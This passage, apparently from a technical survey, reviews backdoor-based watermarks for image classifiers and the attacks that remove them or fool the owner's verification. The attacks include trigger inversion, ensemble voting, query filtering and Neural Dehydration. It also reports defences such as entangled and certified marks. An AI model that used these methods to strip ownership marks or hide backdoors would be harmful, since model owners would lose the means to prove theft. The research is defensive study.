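| CIFAR-10, unrelated picture | 89.77%, 85.34% | 16% | 52% |
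| CIFAR-10, abstract images added after training | 91.55%, 88.25% | 7% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images from the start | 91.85%, 84.73% | 7% | 12% |

Logo and noise marks disappeared almost completely, even though the recovered logo looked nothing like the original to a human. The 52 per cent figure shows how unreliable a single-label mark can be. At one point in training, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model classified about half of the owner's handwritten digits as "airplane", which happened to be the owner's label.

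The abstract-image results are the most surprising, because those hundred pictures share no pattern for the attacker to recover. Seven matches out of 100 is what chance would produce, so the mark was gone. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the recovered patterns. The attacker also reset neurons in the second half of the network, reset its batch normalisation and retrained it, and these changes alone could have disturbed memorised answers. Removal also lowered accuracy by seven points when the owner had trained the mark in from the start. REFIT reports 87.40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a different network trained from scratch with 20 per cent of the labels, so a thief with half as much data may not have gained much from the stolen model.

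A thief can repeat the procedure, but Aiken and colleagues advise against more than three rounds because extra rounds tend to lower accuracy without damaging the mark further. One image per class was enough to remove some marks from the digit classifier but none from the CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Generating a pattern for each image

Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern per class. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks*, instead trained a generator, a network that takes an image x and outputs a change G(x) to add to it. A second network learns to distinguish changed images from originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that keep the picture realistic. To test whether t is the owner's label, the attacker minimises

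$$\lambda_1 \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x+G(x)) - f_t(x+G(x)),\; 0\Big) + \lambda_2\,\lVert G(x)\rVert_2,$$

where f_i is the model's score for class i. The first term reaches zero when class t has the highest score, and the second keeps the change small. (The paper describes t as the image's true class, but minimising the first term would then keep the model's answer correct. The formula makes sense only if t is the class under test.)

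The owner's class stood out because it took a smaller average change to reach. On MNIST, the change had a size of 7.1 to 8.0 for the owner's class and 14.2 to 16.7 for the others. On CIFAR-10, the ranges were 7.1 to 7.7 and 11.2 to 15.5. The attacker then chose the smallest pattern, added it to clean images and fine-tuned the model to classify them correctly.

With 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, this reduced trigger accuracy to 1.4 per cent and the model's accuracy by less than three points. With 2 per cent of the images, trigger accuracy was still 8 to 9 per cent, and the model's accuracy fell from about 86 per cent to between 66 and 68 per cent. Aiken and colleagues had removed a logo from a CIFAR-10 model with less data and a much smaller loss of accuracy, so the generator did not clearly reduce the amount of data a thief needs. The experiments with the generator also covered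 only a white square and the word "TEST", both in the lower right corner, which are the kinds of trigger that inversion handles best.

### When there is no pattern to find

Inversion depends on the trigger being one small pattern that works on many inputs. An owner can avoid any part of that description.

A watermark that uses a list of unrelated images avoids trigger reconstruction, because no addition to an ordinary photograph will reproduce the memorised answers. The search still returns a mask for every class, but the watermark doesn't make any of them abnormally small, especially if the owner drew the labels at random and so spread the triggers over all the classes. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that both Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning leave unrelated-image watermarks largely intact. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe the same limitation in security work, where an attacker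 can plant a backdoor that makes the model misclassify only one or a few chosen images.

A noise pattern works on many inputs, but it covers the whole image, so its mask need not be small. Aiken and colleagues found that the anomaly index struggled to identify the marked class for both noise and unrelated images. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that inversion methods of this type search only for fixed patterns of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in an image's style.

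### Pixel values outside the normal range

In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) evaded Neural Cleanse in a different way, although their main aim was to stop thieves from adding a second mark. Adi and colleagues had found that the owner's triggers survive later fine-tuning better than a thief's. Li and colleagues repeated that test on four tasks and found the opposite every time. On three of the tasks, trigger accuracy after fine-tuning averaged 82 per cent for the thief's mark and 57 per cent for the owner's, so a judge could not use this difference to decide which mark came first.

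Their solution is to make the model's ordinary accuracy depend on the mark. The owner's digital signature determines a block of black and white pixels, usually six by six, and its position in the image. In place of black and white, the owner writes the values −2,000 and 2,000, although normal pixel values in these models lie between 0 and 1. The model must learn to ignore this pattern p and still classify the image correctly, which the researchers call a null embedding. It must also learn to give the owner's label y_W when it sees the inverted pattern, with black and white exchanged. The training loss is

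$$\ell(x, y) + \alpha\,\ell\big(x \oplus \mathrm{inv}(p),\, y_W\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(x \oplus p,\, y\big),$$

where y is the correct label and ⊕ means writing the pattern into the image. The second term plants an ordinary backdoor. The third limits the solutions available to the model for its main task, so the owner has to include it from the start of training.

If a thief trains another pattern of the same kind into the model, the new pattern conflicts with that constraint. When the researchers tried this on six tasks, the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from above 85 per cent to between 11 and 36 per cent, and the thief's mark still failed the check.

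Neural Cleanse did not detect the owner's marks. The marked models' average anomaly index was between 0.9 and 1.8 on the six tasks, usually no higher than that of unmarked models. Li and colleagues explain that the program searches for small changes within the normal range of colours, so it misses their trigger, which is a very large change outside that range.

They then widened the search to values from −2,000 to 2,000. The wider search flagged 6 of 60 marked models, but also 11 of 60 unmarked ones, and it identified the wrong labels in the six marked models. The researchers attribute the false alarms to natural shortcuts, which are small patterns that change a model's answers even though nobody planted them. Many models have such a pattern when the search allows values this extreme.

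The trigger is hard to reconstruct from the weights, but its extreme values create a practical problem for the owner. Common image files store each colour as one of 256 levels, so a service that accepts only such files would never receive a value of 2,000. A service that accepts raw numbers could very easily recognise the trigger and reject it, because its values fall outside the normal range.

### Traces in the parameters

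An attacker may not need to reconstruct the trigger if the backdoor leaves another trace. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 kinds of backdoor against 17 defences. Many of the backdoors used inconspicuous triggers, or produced internal activations similar to those of ordinary images, to evade detectors.

The researchers measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the real trigger to an image. In all ten of the older backdoors they examined this way, a few neurons changed much more than the rest, and removing those neurons disabled the backdoor while largely preserving accuracy. A thief without the trigger cannot make this measurement, but several defences find such neurons indirectly. ANP adds noise to the weights to expose neurons that can activate a backdoor, then prunes them. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model to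 shrink unusually large weights. Both used only 1 per cent of the training data.

These are the shares of triggered CIFAR-10 images that still produced the planted answer:

| Backdoor | No defence | After ANP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a visible patch) | 100% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 99.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Blend (designed to resemble clean images internally) | 99.7% | 67.7% | 22.4% |
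| DFST (designed to avoid simple trigger features) | 100% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Grond (designed to leave no prominent neurons) | 98.0% | 94.0% | 80.1% |

WaNet was designed to be invisible and can defeat inversion methods like Neural Cleanse, yet it was no harder to remove than a visible patch. Each of the 12 backdoors failed against at least one defence that worked on the parameters. Resisting inversion is therefore not enough to make a watermark secure.

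Grond, the researchers' own design, shows that an owner can also hide this trace. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. After each pass through the training data, the trainer identifies the neurons most sensitive to changes in their inputs and replaces their weights with the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. One pruning method reduced the backdoor's success rate to 4 per cent when this step was omitted, but left it at 88 per cent when the step was included. Neural Cleanse detected at most 5 of 20 Grond models, and two newer inversion methods detected none.

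However, the experiments are about sabotage, and every trigger in them is a pattern or transformation that works on many images. They do not measure how prominent the neurons behind a hundred separately memorised pictures would be.

### Outvoting the marked model

All these attacks change the model. A thief who offers the model as an online service can leave it unchanged and interfere with the watermark check instead. The owner sees only the answers that the service returns, and the thief controls those answers. A court that obtained the weights would find the mark intact, but the owner may first need a positive result from the public service to persuade a court to order the thief to disclose them.

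Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, proposed two ways for a thief to avoid returning a trigger's secret label. In the first, the thief steals several models for the same task from different companies and returns their most common answer. The models usually agree on ordinary inputs, so the service remains accurate. Only one company's model gives the secret label for that company's triggers, and the others tend to outvote it.

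With three models and ten classes, we can estimate how often the service would still return the owner's label for a trigger. Suppose the other two models output labels at random. At least one of them matches the owner's label with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which gives that label a majority. All three outputs differ with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the service then picks one at random, so it returns the owner's label in a third of those cases. The total probability is 0.19 + 0.72/3 = 0.43.

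The experiment used digit classifiers, each watermarked with ten abstract images. On average, owners could verify 34 per cent of their triggers when three models voted and at most 25.5 per cent when seven did. The result for three models is somewhat below the estimate, perhaps because separately trained models often give a strange image the same label. With so few triggers, the difference could also be due to chance.

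Hitaj and Mancini conclude that the owner could no longer prove theft. That is true for ten triggers, since an unmarked model matches three or more of ten random labels about 7 per cent of the time. With a hundred triggers and the same surviving share, the owner could still prove it, because an unmarked model would match at least 25 of 100 only about once in 76,000 attempts, and at least 34 less than once in ten billion. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, they put the surviving share at about 15 per cent for seven models, and 15 matches out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence. Voting defeats an owner who insists on a high match rate or has very few triggers. It also requires the thief to steal several good models and run them all for every query.

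### Filtering the owner's queries

The second method needs only one stolen model. The thief trains a small classifier, the detector, to distinguish ordinary photographs from possible triggers, using the stolen model's internal features as input. When the detector flags a query, the service returns a random label, because a refusal might alert the owner.

Hitaj and Mancini trained detectors on photographs and abstract images, using five well-known ImageNet networks as the stolen models. The detectors were 93 to 96 per cent accurate, and each pass through the training data took less than two seconds on a laptop. But if a detector errs equally often on both kinds of image, 4 to 7 per cent of honest customers' queries will also get random answers. And if it misses seven of 100 triggers, the owner will still collect seven matches, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

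A better detector would close that gap, and the thief can train one if they know how the owner makes triggers. This is often public. For others to trust a mark, they must be able to check that a claimant produced the triggers from a registered key by a fixed procedure, and a thief can run the same procedure to generate training examples. Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network* (2023), score a scheme's resistance to such filtering as

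$$\mathrm{CAS} = 2\left(1 - \max_f \mathrm{AUC}(f)\right),$$

where AUC(f) is the probability that filter f finds a random trigger more suspicious than a random ordinary query. If the best filter can only guess, its AUC is 0.5 and the score is 1. If its AUC is 0.9, the score is 0.2, and a perfect filter gives 0. Nobody can test every possible filter, so in practice the score is an upper limit. The researchers tried four types of filter on triggers made from noise, stamps, faint perturbations and out-of-range pixels. The limits fell as the thief collected more examples.

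Their countermeasure is to use ordinary training images as triggers. The owner chooses N images and computes a hash code c_n for each. The labels come from a chain that starts with the owner's key, b₁ = Key:

$$l_n = L(b_n \,\|\, c_n), \qquad b_{n+1} = h(b_n \,\|\, c_n),$$

where ‖ joins two codes, h is a one-way hash function and L converts a code into a label. The owner registers the key and a single hash that summarises all the images, then trains the model to give the assigned labels. A judge can later recompute every label. The thief has no way to recognise the triggers as they arrive, because they come from the same source as ordinary queries and only the full set reveals the registered hash.

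The filters could not separate these triggers from normal images, and the owner's queries still got the planted answers. Teaching the model 100 wrong answers about ordinary images did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.49 per cent, compared with 92.40 to 92.47 per cent for the four other kinds of trigger.

However, triggers of this kind are more vulnerable to voting. Other companies' models usually agree on the correct label for an ordinary photograph, whereas their answers to an abstract image are unpredictable. In a vote among three models, the other two would therefore outvote the owner's almost every time. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images also becomes a more direct threat, because the thief is teaching the model the right answers for pictures very similar to the triggers. Li and colleagues tested filtering and accuracy, but neither of these attacks.

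## 2021 to 2023: marks tied to the model's task, and the attacks that tested them

Most removal methods work because the backdoor is separate from the model's ordinary task. A thief can prune neurons that only the triggers activate, or train the model on ordinary images until its trained responses to the triggers fade. Several groups of defenders tried to make the network rely on the same features for triggers and ordinary images, reasoning that nobody could then remove the mark without damaging the model.

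Taken literally, that goal is impossible. A watermark is evidence only because independently trained models lack it, so accurate models without the mark must exist. At best, a defender can hope that removing the mark without losing accuracy takes about as much data and computing as training from scratch.

### Mixing triggers with ordinary images

The best-known attempt is the entangled watermark, which Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020; published at a security conference in 2021). It is mainly meant to survive copying of the model.

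Sharing neurons between the two tasks is not enough for this, as a toy example in the paper demonstrates. A network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should output 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to output 1 whenever x₂ is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. Writing R(z) for the larger of z and 0, the owner can achieve both with a network that outputs 1 when

$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1 > 0.$$

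For ordinary inputs, the left side simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives the correct answer. When x₂ is −1, the left side equals x₁, so the output is 1 for any positive x₁. A copy trained on the answers to ordinary inputs learned 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1 instead. This function is almost the same on ordinary inputs, but when x₂ is −1 its value is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0. In the original, the neuron R(x₂ + 2) helped produce both the ordinary answers and the response to x₂ = −1, but the copy could reproduce the ordinary answers without it.

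Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to represent triggers and ordinary images in similar ways. They measure the similarity with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which other researchers had developed to study how classes overlap inside a network:

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/T}}.$$

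Each x is a layer's output for one image, and y labels that image as a trigger or an ordinary picture. The temperature T sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The fraction compares a point's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all the points.

If a trigger's two neighbours are another trigger at distance 1 and an ordinary picture at distance 2, the fraction at T = 1 is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) = 0.95, and the trigger adds 0.05 to the loss. If the neighbours swap places, the fraction drops to 0.05 and the trigger adds 3.05. A high loss therefore means that the groups are mixed.

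The owner wants them mixed, so the training loss subtracts this quantity at every layer l:

$$L = L_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \mathrm{SNNL}^{(l)},$$

where L_CE is the usual classification loss and κ sets how strongly training favours mixing. After every few ordinary batches, the owner inserts one that combines triggers with pictures of the class whose label the triggers carry, and applies the extra term only to that batch.

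### Which class should pass for which?

The owner takes images from a source class, adds a pattern such as a small square, and gives them the label of a target class. Jia and colleagues recommend a target class with a different meaning from the source, so that an unmarked model would be unlikely to make the same mistake. A horizontal line near the top of a handwritten "1" would be a poor pattern for the target "7", because it makes the digit look like a "7" and an unmarked model might well label it that way. The owner can place the pattern where the gradient of the neighbour loss is largest, then adjust the images to make a separate clean model less confident in the target label.

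Lukas and colleagues rebuilt the scheme using the two classes that the network found most similar. On CIFAR-10 they relabelled deer as frogs, and on ImageNet they relabelled tiger sharks as hammerheads. Similar classes should be easier to entangle, but independently trained models also confuse them more often. On ImageNet, an owner using this pair would need more than 16 per cent of the triggers to match before the result counted as evidence of copying. For a mark that put a logo on tiger sharks and labelled them "stingray", the threshold was 0.2 per cent.

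### What survived copying

In the main experiment, the thief knows the network's design and has all the owner's training images but not their labels. The thief labels the images with the marked model and trains a new network on them. Each trigger figure below is the share of trigger images that received the owner's label, minus the same share for an unmarked model. The ordinary mark used the same training without the entangling term.

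| Task | Accuracy, ordinary and entangled mark | Entangled triggers before copying | Ordinary triggers after copying | Entangled triggers after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03%, 98.91% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 90.48%, 90.31% | 87.8% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 98.11%, 97.50% | 96.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.64%, 88.33% | 94.2% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
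| CIFAR-10 | 85.82%, 85.41% | 25.7% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11%, 53.85% | 67.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Entangling clearly helped on the easier tasks. On CIFAR-10 the mark was weak even before any attack, and the share that survived, 18.7 per cent, varied by about 12 points between runs. The deeper networks in the last three rows use residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged. Jia and colleagues found that pictures with a small square were hard to entangle in these networks, so they used pictures from another dataset instead.

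They calculate that an owner could claim ownership with 95 per cent confidence in all six cases using fewer than 100 queries. At that confidence level, one honest developer in twenty would fail the test, which is too many for a court. The owner can lower that rate by testing more images that carry the pattern.

The copies also resisted several attempts to remove the remaining watermark. Pruning reduced trigger success below 20 per cent only after accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Neural Cleanse gave the entangled models trained on clothing images an average anomaly index of 1.24, below its alarm level of 2, while models with the ordinary mark scored 8.84. A filter on the network's internal activations detected 99.9 per cent of the triggers but also flagged enough normal pictures to lower the service's accuracy by seven points.

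A thief who knows the scheme can run it in reverse, training the copy to separate suspected triggers from the target class. In this test the thief also knew the trigger pattern and had to guess only the two classes. On the clothing task, a correct guess reduced trigger success from 48.8 to 6.3 per cent. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that training a model for each would defeat the purpose of stealing one. But even a wrong guess reduced trigger success to 22.8 per cent, so a thief could weaken the watermark considerably without finding the right pair.

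The protection requires about 1.5 to 2 times as much training. Wen, Li and colleagues pursued the same aim more simply in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They made triggers by blending pictures from the owner's training data, so that the mark relies on features the model already needs. They also masked random weights during training, which spreads the mark across the other weights.

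### Eleven schemes under the same attacks

In their joint test, Lukas and colleagues tried a much wider range of attacks on the entangled mark than its designers had. They surveyed 29 attack methods, including some that nobody had used against watermarks before. An attack succeeded if it brought the mark below a detection threshold and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five points.

Few of the schemes came with a threshold, so the researchers estimated one for each. They generated 100 keys, each with 100 triggers or bits, tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would pass 5 per cent of the time. For abstract images on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15.04 per cent. A binomial calculation gives nearly the same figure, since an unmarked model would average 10 matches in 100 by chance, with a standard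 deviation of 3, and 10 + 1.645 × 3 = 14.9.

These thresholds make removal much harder than a requirement of 95 matches out of 100 would. On ImageNet the threshold for abstract images was 0.66 per cent, so one match counted as a surviving mark. An unmarked model gets at least one match about 9.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate is somewhat too lenient towards the owner.

The owner and the attacker could each choose from several settings. For every combination, the attack's score was the accuracy of the resulting model if the mark was gone, and zero if it was not. Suppose the best attack produces a model with 93 per cent accuracy against one of the owner's settings and 91 per cent against another. The owner picks the second. A scheme is robust only if it has a setting against which every attack scores zero. The paper calls the outcome a Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain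 by changing its choice. In practice a thief has no triggers and cannot see which settings worked, so the results describe the best an attack can achieve.

As mentioned earlier, no scheme passed. Among the marks that an owner verifies with triggers, the attacks based on copying did the most damage:

| Mark | Threshold, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Copying into the same design | Copying into a different design | Copying into a pre-trained model |
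|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 7.2%, 0.2% | Removed on both | Removed on both | Removed on both |
| Noise | 48.7%, 2.3% | Removed on both | Removed on both | Removed on CIFAR-10 only |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 14.9%, 0.7% | Removed on both | Removed on both | Removed on both |
| Abstract images, random labels | 15.0%, 0.7% | Removed on both | Removed on both | Removed on both |
| Entangled | 5.2%, 16.4% | Survived on both | Removed on CIFAR-10 only | Removed on both |

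As its designers had promised, the entangled mark survived on both datasets when the thief trained a copy with the same architecture. It failed when the thief started from a network that someone else had already trained, which Lukas and colleagues call transfer learning. They took a public model that Google had trained on Open Images, a large photograph collection, replaced its output layer, and trained it for five passes on the marked model's answers. They suggest that the entangled mark depends on simple features in the early layers. A copy trained from random weights has to learn those features from the marked model, while a pre-trained network already has its own.

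The unrelated-picture mark had survived copying in Lee and colleagues' test, probably because their attacker, unlike the one in these copying tests, also queried the model with pictures from outside its classes. When Lukas and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 models using only pictures from Open Images, almost every mark survived. A thief who wants to remove the mark would therefore do better to query the model only with the kinds of image it was built for.

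On CIFAR-10, transfer learning removed every mark that the owner had trained into the model. DAWN, in which the owner's service deliberately answers a small share of queries wrongly, is the one exception in the paper's results table, but the paper's text counts it as removed. On ImageNet, two marks survived transfer learning. Adding label smoothing, which trains the copy on a blend of the marked model's answer and equal probabilities for all classes, removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

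Training an unmarked model on one graphics card took about an hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Transfer learning took about 40 per cent as long for CIFAR-10 and 23 hours for ImageNet. At the cloud prices of the time, this reduced the cost for ImageNet from $43 to $10. The thief therefore saves very little on computing, and the main gain is in labels. An ImageNet thief needs at least 500,000 suitable pictures. For CIFAR-10, about 5,000 pictures were enough with a pre-trained network and 20,000 without one.

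Attacks that modify the stolen weights need less data and computation. They removed every mark on CIFAR-10, including the abstract images, and some took negligible time to remove. The entangled mark was among the slowest to remove, and on ImageNet it was the only one that survived every attack of this kind. Removing it there took a different kind of attack, and the thief lost three points of accuracy, compared with at most two for the other marks.

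Entangling can also damage a model in a way that is easy to miss. Some models with a logo or entangled mark stopped recognising one class altogether. With 1,000 classes, this lowers overall accuracy, the usual measure of fidelity, by only about 0.1 percentage points, but customers who need that class would certainly notice.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

These tests cover only the attacks someone has thought of. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) looked for a mark that provably survives any change to the weights up to a certain size. They measured this size by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters.

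The verifier does not test the suspect model directly. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter, measure the trigger accuracy, repeat this many times, and take the median. If h(θ) is that median for parameters θ, then

$$h(\theta + v) \ge q_p(\theta), \qquad p = \Phi(-\rho/\sigma), \qquad \text{for every change } v \text{ with } \lVert v \rVert_2 < \rho.$$

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and q_p(θ) is the p-quantile of trigger accuracy among noisy versions of the original model.

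With σ = 1 and ρ = 1, p is 0.16. Suppose 16 per cent of the noisy versions score 51 per cent or less. When the thief moves the weights by less than 1, the whole cloud of noisy versions moves by the same amount. The worst shift is straight towards the low-scoring region. If the centre of the cloud was one standard deviation from that region's boundary, it ends up almost at the boundary, so the low-scoring share grows from 16 to at most 50 per cent. The median therefore cannot fall below 51 per cent, however the thief chose the change.

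The owner prepares for this test by adding noise to the weights while training on the triggers. The extra work doubled the training time and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.3 to 86.0 per cent. In return, Bansal and colleagues could guarantee these trigger accuracies for logo marks:

| Distance moved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
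| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than this. In the first pass through the CIFAR-10 data, it moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at 0.001. A thief would move the weights beyond a guarantee of radius 1 after about a third of a pass at the lower rate and a twentieth of a pass at the higher one.

The researchers defend the radius by arguing that larger ones are meaningless. When they searched for the most damaging change of size 1.8, the model's accuracy fell to 8.4 per cent, no better than a random network. But that is the worst model at that distance, and a thief looks for a good one. Fine-tuning finds models that are much further away and still accurate.

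The guarantee also requires access to the parameters, because the verifier has to add noise to them. An owner who can only query a service has to test the triggers in the usual way, without a guarantee. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at the higher rate, the CIFAR-10 model gave the owner's label for 11 per cent of the triggers, compared with 14 per cent for a model marked without noise. The noise helped more when the thief trained a model on the marked model's labels. That model gave the owner's label for 81 per cent of the triggers, compared with 30 per cent when the mark was made without noise.

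The noisy test still found all the CIFAR-10 triggers after both attacks, which were well outside the guaranteed range. It found none when the thief used the approach of Shafieinejad and colleagues, which combines the marked model's labels with a penalty on large weights. An owner should also confirm that unmarked models fail the noisy test. Bansal and colleagues assume that these models match the triggers less often than chance, but the triggers all share one label, and a badly disturbed network may give every input the same label.

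### Training against nearby models without the mark

Adding random noise to the weights is an inefficient way to prepare a watermark for a thief's attempts to remove it. In a space with d dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length in any particular direction. ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has roughly 11 million parameters, so the fraction is about 1/3,300. Noise will therefore rarely move the weights far in the one direction that erases the mark.

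Gan, Li and colleagues searched for such directions deliberately in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023). They found many models close to a marked one that had lost the watermark, which helps to explain why fine-tuning so often reaches one. Their defence is to find these neighbours during training and teach them the mark again. In the notation used earlier for the ordinary and trigger losses, the objective has the form

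$$\min_\theta \left[ L_O(\theta) + \alpha \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho} L_T(\theta + v) \right],$$

where v is a change to the weights, ρ limits its size and α sets the weight of the triggers. The inner maximum looks for the nearby model that answers the triggers worst. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that even this model answers them well.

A small change v to the weights raises the trigger loss L_T by about v · ∇L_T. The most harmful change of size ρ points along the gradient and raises the loss by about ρ‖∇L_T‖. Training against this change therefore flattens the trigger loss around the marked model. This also slows forgetting, because the first step of fine-tuning raises the trigger loss in proportion to the square of the gradient's norm.

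Gan and colleagues report that their marks withstood many removal attacks better than earlier marks did. Their method needs no special test, unlike the smoothing method, so an owner can verify the mark through a public service. However, it offers no guarantee, because the gradient search can miss nearby parameter settings that erase the mark, and a thief can change the parameters by more than ρ.

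### Rebuilding the triggers from the weights

*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an attack from the same year, exploits the fact that a marked model has to memorize its triggers. It reconstructs trigger-like images from the model and then trains the model to unlearn them. Unlike trigger inversion, it starts from random pixels and rebuilds whole images, so it can also be used against watermarks whose triggers are a list of unrelated images.

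For each class c, the attacker optimises a batch B of 250 images so that the model assigns them to c. Many images would satisfy this, so the attacker also uses a record that the model keeps of its own training. Batch normalisation layers store the average μ and variance σ² of the values that passed through them. Owners show the triggers to the network far more often than other images, so the triggers leave a trace in these figures. The attacker penalises any mismatch:

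$$\sum_{l} \lVert \mu_l(B) - \mu_l \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(B) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert^2 .$$

The sum leaves out the last two such layers to give the search more freedom within the class. The images rebuilt for an entangled mark contained the white squares of the real triggers, and those for abstract images had similar coloured fringes.

The attacker next checks whether all the triggers share a label. A class with many varied and often repeated triggers should be unusually stable, so the attacker adds noise to the rebuilt images and the weights, then measures how often the images for each class keep their label. If one class is far more stable than the rest, the attacker keeps only the images rebuilt for it.

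Some of those images resemble the class's normal members more than its triggers. The attacker ranks them by how strongly they activate the neurons most typical of the batch. The top half stand in for normal images and keep their label. The bottom half stand in for triggers, and the attacker fine-tunes the model to give them other labels. With a single-label mark, the attacker therefore needs no real images.

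Lu and colleagues tested ten kinds of mark with 1,000 labelled images, which is 2 per cent of the training data. They published scores rescaled to put each scheme's detection threshold θ at 50 per cent. A published score S corresponds to a trigger accuracy of 2(1 − θ)S − (1 − 2θ), which gives these results:

| Mark | CIFAR-10 accuracy, before and after | Triggers matched | CIFAR-100 accuracy, before and after | Triggers matched |
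|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 93.8%, 93.1% | 3% | 76.3%, 75.1% | 0% |
| Noise | 94.1%, 93.1% | 0% | 76.7%, 73.9% | 2% |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 93.7%, 92.7% | 0% | 75.9%, 73.1% | 9% |
| Out-of-range pixels | 93.3%, 91.4% | 6% | 73.7%, 71.0% | 3% |
| Entangled | 94.0%, 93.3% | 0% | 67.7%, 67.1% | 0% |
| Abstract images, random labels | 93.9%, 86.0% | 13% | 75.6%, 64.8% | 22% |
| Slightly altered images, correct labels | 93.0%, 88.1% | 12% | 65.8%, 65.4% | 17% |
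| Ordinary images, wrong labels | 92.9%, 88.2% | 7% | 76.0%, 62.8% | 20% |
| Nearly invisible logo | 91.2%, 90.1% | 8% | 67.2%, 65.1% | 14% |
| Pixels set by a signature | 94.0%, 88.5% | 9% | 65.2%, 64.5% | 18% |

The entangled mark disappeared completely, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.7 points. These results refute the claim that removing an entangled mark must harm the model's performance on its task. Entangling did protect the mark against fine-tuning at a high learning rate, an attack that does not involve locating the mark. With the same 1,000 images, this attack left 64 per cent of the entangled triggers working, but only 4 per cent of the logo triggers.

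The watermark by Li, Wenger and colleagues, which uses out-of-range pixels and also ties the mark to the model's accuracy, shows the same contrast. Fine-tuning removed the mark but cut accuracy from 93.3 to 66.1 per cent, while Neural Dehydration removed it with a drop of less than two points. This is probably because, even with shared features, the later layers still have to separate a deer with a square from a plain deer, and the attacker can retrain that decision while leaving the features largely unchanged.

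On CIFAR-10 models, the attack used no data and removed every mark in the first five rows, lowering accuracy by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Lu and colleagues did not try the attack without data on the other five marks, because it treats those as having many labels and in that case needs real images to preserve accuracy.

Those five marks also resisted removal best on CIFAR-100, where all of them stayed above their detection thresholds, as did two of the single-label marks. With abstract images, the attacked model still matched 22 of the 100 random labels. An unmarked model would do so less than once in 10²² attempts, so the owner would still have had overwhelming evidence. The attack also reduced the model's accuracy by almost 11 points. Abstract images also survived on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had only 2,000 unlabelled pictures from CIFAR-100. The model still gave 31 of the 100 secret labels, and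 its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that the borrowed pictures activate some of the same neurons as the abstract images, so training on them helps to preserve the mark.

For a thief with little data, the attack is much more practical than copying the model. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it removed the entangled mark and left the model 93.3 per cent accurate. Lu and colleagues' version of the combined copying attack, using the same number of images, produced a model that was only 66.3 per cent accurate. Lukas and colleagues had found 5,000 images enough for transfer learning, so the two groups probably used different pre-trained models or settings.

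An owner who knows about Neural Dehydration can try to thwart it with decoy triggers. Lu and colleagues added 200 decoys, all with the same label, to a model marked with 100 abstract images. The attack misclassified the mark as a single-label one and concentrated on the wrong images, leaving about 93 per cent of the real triggers intact. The decoys lowered the model's accuracy from 93.9 to 89.4 per cent. A thief who suspected decoys could skip the detection step and treat every mark as having many labels. On CIFAR-10, this still removed a logo mark and lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points.

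## 2023: latent watermarks, which respond only after the owner changes the weights

A thief can reconstruct a trigger, unlearn it or filter it out of the queries because the stolen model responds to it. In 2023 Fu and Li proposed OVLA, a scheme in which the released model does not respond to the trigger. The model classifies trigger images as correctly as any others, and gives the owner's chosen label only after someone adds the secret weight key δ to its parameters.

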